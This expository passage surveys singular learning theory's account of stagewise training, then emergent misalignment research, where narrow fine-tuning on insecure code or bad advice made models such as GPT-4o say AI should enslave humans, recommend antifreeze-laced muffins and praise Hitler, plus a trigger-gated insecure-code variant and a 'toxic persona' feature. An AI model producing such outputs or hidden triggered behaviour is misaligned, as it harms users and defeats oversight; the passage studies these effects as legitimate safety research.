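If λ measures the complexity of what a network has learned, it should change when the network learns something new. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to continue series of number pairs, where each series followed its own hidden linear rule.

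They estimated λ throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. This gave five stages for each model. Only then did they look for changes in what the model did and how it worked inside. They found the following in the first four stages of the language model:

- Up to step 900, it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the current one alone.
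- Up to step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens.
- Up to step 8,500, parts of its first layer came to focus on the previous token.
- Up to step 17,000, parts of its second layer learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same continuation would follow.

They found no significant change in the fifth stage. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. So the λ curve, which contains no information about language, identified moments when the model's abilities changed. But the theory did not predict what the model would learn at each stage. The measures for the last two stages came from earlier research on the same kind of transformer.

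The estimates of λ also fell in some stages, including the third stage of the language model. The simple account of the trade-off, in which a learner accepts more complexity in return for a lower loss, explains only increases in λ. Hoogland and colleagues say the decreases still lack a full theoretical explanation.

The second model shows that a low λ is not a reliable sign of good generalisation. At first it ignored the number pairs and always predicted roughly zero, then it learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, λ, the theory's measure of complexity, fell markedly. Over the same period, the model kept improving on typical series but got worse on unfamiliar ones with unusually large numbers.

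### An agent that learns to find cheese

Much of the recent work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation whose members include Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet. In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Hoogland compared AI to the early steam engine, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that standard tests cannot establish that a system is safe, and that alignment needs a theory of how the structure of the data shapes that of the network.

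*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the question of goals. It extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with the agent's average regret. After n episodes, a region of policies with average regret G has a free energy of about nG + λ log n. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average return from its starting point, which holds in games without chance events.

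They predicted from this that training would alternate between plateaus and sudden drops in regret, and that λ would rise at each drop. To test this, they used a simplified version of the cheese-in-the-corner game with no inner walls. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. They trained 25 networks and estimated λ during three phases.

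| Phase | What the agent did | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Headed for the corner, through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

Both predictions held. The estimates varied a lot between networks, with standard deviations of 47 in the second phase and 85 in the third, but the averages were far apart. The test was fairly easy to pass, since researchers had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages and λ increase in other kinds of training.

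Elliott and colleagues identified the phases by looking at many training runs, and did not forecast which policy an agent would adopt. They did predict when agents would switch from the first phase to the second, with errors of at most about 9%, but their formula was fitted to the training settings, such as how often the cheese was in the corner, and did not use λ.

The theory suggests what a real forecast would look like. The last two phases differ in λ by about 203. If the corner policy's regret were only 0.01 higher (an invented figure), a Bayesian learner would switch to the cheese after about 250,000 episodes. A forecaster could calculate this number for a new game before training the agent, provided that both candidate policies were known and could be measured. But it is unclear how to convert episodes in a Bayesian calculation into steps of SGD.

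For goal misgeneralisation, the most interesting case is training with the cheese always in the corner, where both policies have zero regret and λ should determine which one is favoured. The values of 126 and 329 don't apply there because they come from the mixed training. When the cheese is always in the corner, a cheese-seeking agent's λ should be lower, because parameters that matter only when the cheese is elsewhere can also vary without raising regret. Measuring λ for both policies under those conditions would be worthwhile, since agents trained this way are known to go to the corner.

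Elliott and colleagues conclude more broadly that if training stops early enough, it can produce a simple policy with slightly higher regret instead of the one the developers intended. In one of their runs, the agent would have sought the corner if training had stopped partway through. They also suggest that an AI system trained in many environments might learn to gather resources everywhere, because this could be simpler than a separate policy for each environment. This is speculation, and as with the counting arguments for scheming, nobody has measured the λ of either policy.

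### Two rules for brackets

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came closer to predicting which of two tied solutions a network would learn. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that the brackets were properly nested or just that there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string ")(" passes the second test but fails the first, so the two rules can give different answers on new strings, just as "red door" and "nearest door" can pick out different doors in a new building.

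Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the λ of each rule. They then changed how often different examples appeared, to raise the λ of the rule they did not want. The most useful examples were strings that were almost nested or almost equal in number. When they retrained the networks on the altered data, the share that learned each rule shifted as the theory predicted.

This is better evidence than the stages in the cheese game, because the prediction was made before the retraining and concerned behaviour that the training data did not determine. But it predicted only the direction of a shift, and in a classifier, which has no goal in the ordinary sense. The method also requires someone to know both rules and have networks that follow them, so a developer who has never thought of "nearest door" cannot measure its λ.

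### What the formula leaves out

Some critics doubt that the theory explains much even about Bayesian learners. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Its counterexample is a 15-parameter learner that fits polynomials, to which the theory applies as much as it does to a neural network.

For a smaller example of the difficulty, suppose a learner fits a line through the origin and computes the slope as a³, where a is its only parameter. If the true slope is 0, λ is 1/6, and for any other slope it is 1/2. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data is λ/n, so this learner does best when the true slope is 0. If we change the design so that the slope is 5 + a³, it does best when the true slope is 5. The theory describes both learners correctly, but it doesn't explain why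 real networks have low λ for the functions people care about. The Oxford group's experiments on random networks address this question more directly.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the formula becomes exact only as n goes to infinity, and that for a network with a huge number of parameters, the error at realistic amounts of data could be very large. If the terms the formula omits differ by 10 between two rival goals, the odds between those goals change by a factor of about 22,000.

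### SGD is not a Bayesian sampler

The most common objection is that developers do not train networks by Bayesian inference. *Math for AI safety* describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to SGD. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship between SGD and Bayesian learning an open challenge, and Wang and Murfet describe the match between them as a hypothesis.

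Some evidence supports the hypothesis, including the Oxford group's finding that SGD and Bayesian sampling favour mostly the same functions. But the posterior doesn't include the learning rate or batch size, and both affect λ. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to almost zero in most cases. SGD does seem to favour degenerate solutions, but how strongly depends on training settings that Watanabe's formula doesn't include.

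One reply is to derive a modified posterior for SGD. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stages of training as a fluid spreading through porous rock, where some regions are hard to reach. They conclude that, for reasonable training settings, SGD roughly follows the local Bayesian posterior, adjusted for how accessible each region is.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, investigates how noise could move a network towards a lower λ after it already fits its data perfectly. The loss w₁⁴w₂², for example, is zero along two lines that cross at the origin. On the line w₂ = 0, λ is 1/2, and on the line w₁ = 0 it is 1/4. Suppose training has reached the first line and noise keeps nudging the weights. The valley around this line widens towards the crossing, which leaves the weights more room there, so on average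 they drift that way. The average pull is 2 divided by the distance to the crossing, so it strengthens as the weights get closer. Once they reach the second line, they stay on it.

The mechanism is plausible, but so far it applies only to an idealised version of SGD. Larsson assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that the loss is smooth, which excludes networks with ReLU units. He derives what the motion should look like for very small steps without proving that the process converges to it.

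Even in this idealised picture, the weights can only move through settings that fit the data. If "red door" and "nearest door" lie in separate valleys with no such path between them, this kind of noise will not move a network from one to the other. A Bayesian learner with enough data would put almost all its probability on the valley with the lower λ, but a training run that began in the other valley could stay there.

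## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

The result of training can depend on its starting point, and developers usually start the later stages of a language model's training from a network pretrained on text. After some training as an assistant, they may fine-tune the model, or train it further on a much smaller dataset. In early 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset can change such a model's answers to questions on almost any topic.

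### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were studying how well language models can describe themselves. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an unmentioned security flaw, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The fine-tuning led to insecure code, as intended. But when the researchers asked a fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, it answered 40 out of 100, so they tried ordinary questions. Its answers included a statement that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

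Emergent misalignment is the researchers' name for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. GPT-4o gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. The lower figure is the fairer estimate of how far the effect spreads because, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers hand-picked the eight questions and registered the 48 in advance. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when asked for code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

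Betley's group also varied the fine-tuning data, with results that The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* summarises.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | many |
| 500 examples of insecure code | few |
| The same requests with secure code | none |
| The same insecure code, requested for teaching purposes | none |
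| Insecure code only after a trigger in the request | only when the trigger is present |

The teaching version is the most informative control because it has the same answers as the harmful dataset and differs only in the requests.

The group also compared the insecure-code model with "jailbroken" models, which had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than the jailbroken models did, yet it gave malicious answers to innocent questions more often, so it had not simply lost its training to refuse.

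### What the experts expected

Before publishing, Betley's group described possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. When the paper came out, many people online called the finding obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts an exchange in which one critic argued that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Owain Evans, a member of Betley's group, replied that the surveyed researchers had not known the results and had not expected them.

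The critic's argument sounds convincing, but so would the opposite argument, that 6,000 examples about code should affect only code. Ratings of surprise are less precise than probabilities, so nobody can score this survey as exactly as the forecasts about the maze-solving mouse. The survey is still good evidence that people who knew the field well could not foresee how this kind of training would generalise.

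### Cleaner datasets and a misleading cure

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with better datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports. The resulting models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and up to 40% of their answers were misaligned. The 40% is not directly comparable with Betley's 5.9%, because the rate depends heavily on the questions.

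Turner and colleagues found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They could also produce it by training only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to the original weights, which stay fixed. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 adapter has about 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. The effect also appeared when they trained all the weights, so the restriction to small additions does not cause it.

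Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on the incorrect answers, but not after fine-tuning on the correct ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. This is further evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning causes the effect by removing safety training.

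Wang and colleagues then trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written answer, but these models also became broadly misaligned. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and that training may draw on something the model already represents.

Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code also reversed the effect, and the model then gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time.

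Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, examined such recoveries more closely by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The first phase misaligned the model, and about 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the rate of misalignment. The model then stayed aligned through the third phase. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

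Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed and depends on superficial features of the data. The response-length result supports this conclusion for the recovery from misalignment, but it does not explain the initial misalignment, which they reproduced. It also gives researchers a reason to check answer length in other studies that report quick recovery, since datasets of good and bad advice can differ in ways other than the quality of the advice, such as length.

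### A solution that pretraining makes cheap

The insecure-code data fit at least two rules. One is to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and the other is to give harmful answers to everybody. Both get a low loss on the fine-tuning data, just as "red door" and "nearest door" both earned full reward in the robot's first building. A pretrained network already computes many features of its input, and fine-tuning can produce new behaviour by changing how much the network relies on them. A solution is easy to reach if it requires only a small change to the existing parameters.

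Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a pretrained model computes two features. The broad one is present in every request for help and has a strength of 10. The narrow one is present only in requests for code and has a strength of 1. Fine-tuning adjusts two weights, both initially 0, that connect these features to harmful answers:

harm = 10 × w₁ + 1 × w₂.

All the fine-tuning examples are requests for code with a target harm of 1. Gradient descent follows the minimum-norm rule and finds the smallest weights that fit, w₁ = 10/101 and w₂ = 1/101. The broad feature therefore contributes 100/101 of the output. On a question unrelated to code, only the broad feature is present, so harm is still about 0.99.

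The purely narrow solution, with weights of 0 and 1, fits the data equally well, but the sum of its squared weights is 1, about a hundred times as large. To get the narrow solution, a developer would have to add training examples of other kinds of requests with harmless answers, which would push w₁ down to 0. The case resembles the delivery robot whose camera registered redness as 2, except that here pretraining has set the strengths.

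Real networks are not linear, and nobody has measured comparable strengths in a language model. But the illustration suggests a testable prediction that if the broad solution is much easier to learn, different ways of training on the same narrow data should keep producing it.

### The search for a narrower solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a less harmful solution by changing the learning schedule, which sets how the step size rises and falls during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules. Some repeatedly raised the step size after lowering it, which might move the network from one valley to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the training data better also gave less harmful answers elsewhere.

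With only 24 test questions, the largest such gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and about 4 points, which suggests that most of the larger gap was noise. Runs with a lower training loss generally gave more harmful answers. The researchers therefore found no meaningfully less harmful solution at a similar loss.

We would expect this result if the broad solution is easy for gradient descent to reach, but the test is fairly weak. The researchers used one model and one dataset, and every run began from the same pretrained weights, so, as they point out, all the runs may have ended in the same low-loss region. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution directly and showed that the broad one is much easier to achieve than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability.

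Zhang's group also tested whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions would later get harmful answers. They recorded the activations for each test question, measured how strongly these pointed along 150 random directions, and used those measurements to fit a linear formula predicting the answers' scores after fine-tuning. The formula explained 20% to 50% of the variance in the scores on questions left out of the fit. It worked with activations from both the pretrained model and the assistant built from it.

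So a model's state after pretraining does contain information about how fine-tuning will generalise. The method cannot yet forecast how a new model will behave, because fitting the formula requires scores from some fine-tuned model. The activations may also partly reflect how much room each question leaves for a harmful answer. A request for advice on a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarise a page of mathematics. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated this room from the question alone, and questions with higher ratings tended to get more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

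### Well-learned tasks

If fine-tuning reuses what a network already has, its effects should spread further when the network has more to reuse. A May 2026 study by Askin and colleagues tested something close to this in an artificial world. They pretrained a small network on meaningless sequences of symbols, organised into five domains and six tasks. The domain determined which sequences could appear, and the task determined which part of the sequence was the answer. Each task had two possible answers, such as the first or last step of the sequence. The researchers called one aligned and the other misaligned, though neither was better in itself.

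In one experiment, a network was first trained to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain. Misaligned answers spread to other domains. They spread further for tasks that the network had performed more accurately before this fine-tuning, and the correlation was strong.

One possible reason is that a network that has learned a task well uses the same computation for it in every domain, so a small change to that computation affects all of them, whereas a network that has learned the task badly may rely on separate heuristics for each domain. This fits the idea that gradient descent favours solutions that need only small changes to the network, but the correlation rests on only six tasks, which may differ in other ways.

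In real language, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers for one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising) in one of three domains (medicine, finance or sport). Misalignment spread easily to other domains but less easily to other tasks. A model that had learned to tutor people badly in medicine was also likely to tutor them badly in finance, but less likely to write harmful critiques. The broad feature in the illustration may therefore apply across topics but be tied to the kind of help a user asks for.

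### Characters learned from text

We cannot tell which broad feature a model will use just from how easy each one is to learn. A popular proposal is that the feature is a character. To predict text written by millions of people, a language model has to learn how different kinds of characters write and behave, including villains, con artists and sarcastic people. These learned characters are called personas.

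Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a rule for predicting generalisation. In their account, a user who talks to an AI assistant is talking to one such character, the Assistant, and later training refines how the model represents it. To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request, then expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, while someone who supplies flawed code because a teacher asked for it is only following instructions. The rule also accounts for the odd finding that models trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, since people who used those names tended to live in the nineteenth century.

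Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes GPT-4o's activations as a mixture of a few features from a list of 2.1 million. They identified the features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice and tested the effect of adding each to the activations, much as the maze researchers did with the cheese vector. The feature with the largest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less harmful.

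This feature was also an early warning sign of misalignment. It was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The harmful answers appeared with larger shares of bad data.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after good advice in the same domain. In the largest model, adding a single feature related to "evil" chatbots raised the rate to 62%. But only a fifth of the features that the researchers flagged as suspicious could induce misalignment, and how much a feature had changed during fine-tuning did not predict its effect.

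The persona explanation is partly compatible with the explanation that fine-tuning favours solutions that are easy to learn. In Wang's version, fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona because this lowers the loss by making the bad answers in the data more probable. The persona would then be the broad, strong feature in the illustration. The two explanations can still differ, because a feature that is easy to learn may not be a persona, and some personas that fit the data may be hard to learn.

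### Where the predictions differ

One clear advantage of the persona rule is that anyone can apply it by reading the training data. It predicts that fine-tuning on insecure code will do no broad harm if the user in the training data asks for insecure code. An explanation based on the solutions gradient descent finds most easily can't predict the result in this case until someone has measured which features each kind of request activates.

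Nadaf tested this case on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He calculated the first step of fine-tuning and found that insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers more than the same code with an educational purpose did. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the push that the two had in common, and ordinary chat pushed harder than either. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. So the persona rule's best-known success did not appear in this model's answers, though the rates were low for both datasets.

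Nadaf also compared the persona account with one in which broad harm is just a by-product of optimising parameters that happen to affect other behaviour as well as the narrow task. He reasoned that the two accounts predict different results when a fixed amount of bad data is spread over more domains. In his experiment, spreading the data over four domains increased broad misalignment, as the persona account predicts.

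However, the minimum-norm rule leads to the same prediction. Suppose the broad feature and the narrow one have equal strength. With one training domain, the broad feature contributes half of the output. With four domains, each with its own narrow feature, it contributes 80%, because the broad weight contributes in all four domains and each narrow weight in only one. The experiment is evidence against the by-product account, but it cannot show whether the broad change comes from a persona or from a feature that fits the data with smaller weights.

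His most dramatic result has a similar weakness. He had the model read the same answers attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. The directions therefore matter for learning bad advice at all, so the result doesn't explain why learning narrow bad advice changes the model's behaviour more broadly.

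Nadaf argues that a strong version of the persona account implies a flat direction in the loss, along which the model's character could shift freely, but he found none. The directions associated with the persona were about seven times as steeply curved as comparable random ones. In the illustration with two weights, the loss is a hundred times as curved along the broad weight as along the narrow one, because a small change to a strong feature's weight has a large effect. A solution that requires only a small change in the weights may therefore lie along a steeply curved direction, not in the flat valleys favoured under singular learning theory. All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, so this link to the geometry of the loss is tentative.

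Settings without characters make it easier to distinguish the persona explanation from the idea that training favours easily learned solutions. The symbols in Askin's artificial world describe no people, but misaligned answers still spread there, and the network's skill at a task predicted how far they spread. This shows that the effects of narrow training can spread without anything like a human persona, which is consistent with the easily-learned-solutions explanation, but not that language models work the same way when personas are available.

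Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. This fits the persona rule, since an answer in the Assistant's voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. Vetter and colleagues note that the phrasing of the machine-written text could also explain the difference.

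Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers that readers had voted down most caused broad misalignment, but so did the most popular ones, to a lesser degree. The effect of the popular answers is harder to explain by character, because helpful chemistry answers are poor evidence that the Assistant is malicious. Perhaps any narrow training undoes some of the model's earlier training as an assistant, in which case the misalignment would have more than one cause.

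Even when the persona rule picks the right character, it is not enough to predict a model's goals. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the rule does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will explain all of the model's behaviour. Betley's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to the selected questions one time in five and acceptable answers otherwise. It was far less consistent than the agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it would be an overstatement to say that it had acquired the goal of harming people.

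*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart, instead of just moving the Assistant towards a worse one. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the role of other characters exactly as it did before. If the Assistant still becomes more villainous while the other characters stay distinct, the shift does not depend on that damage.
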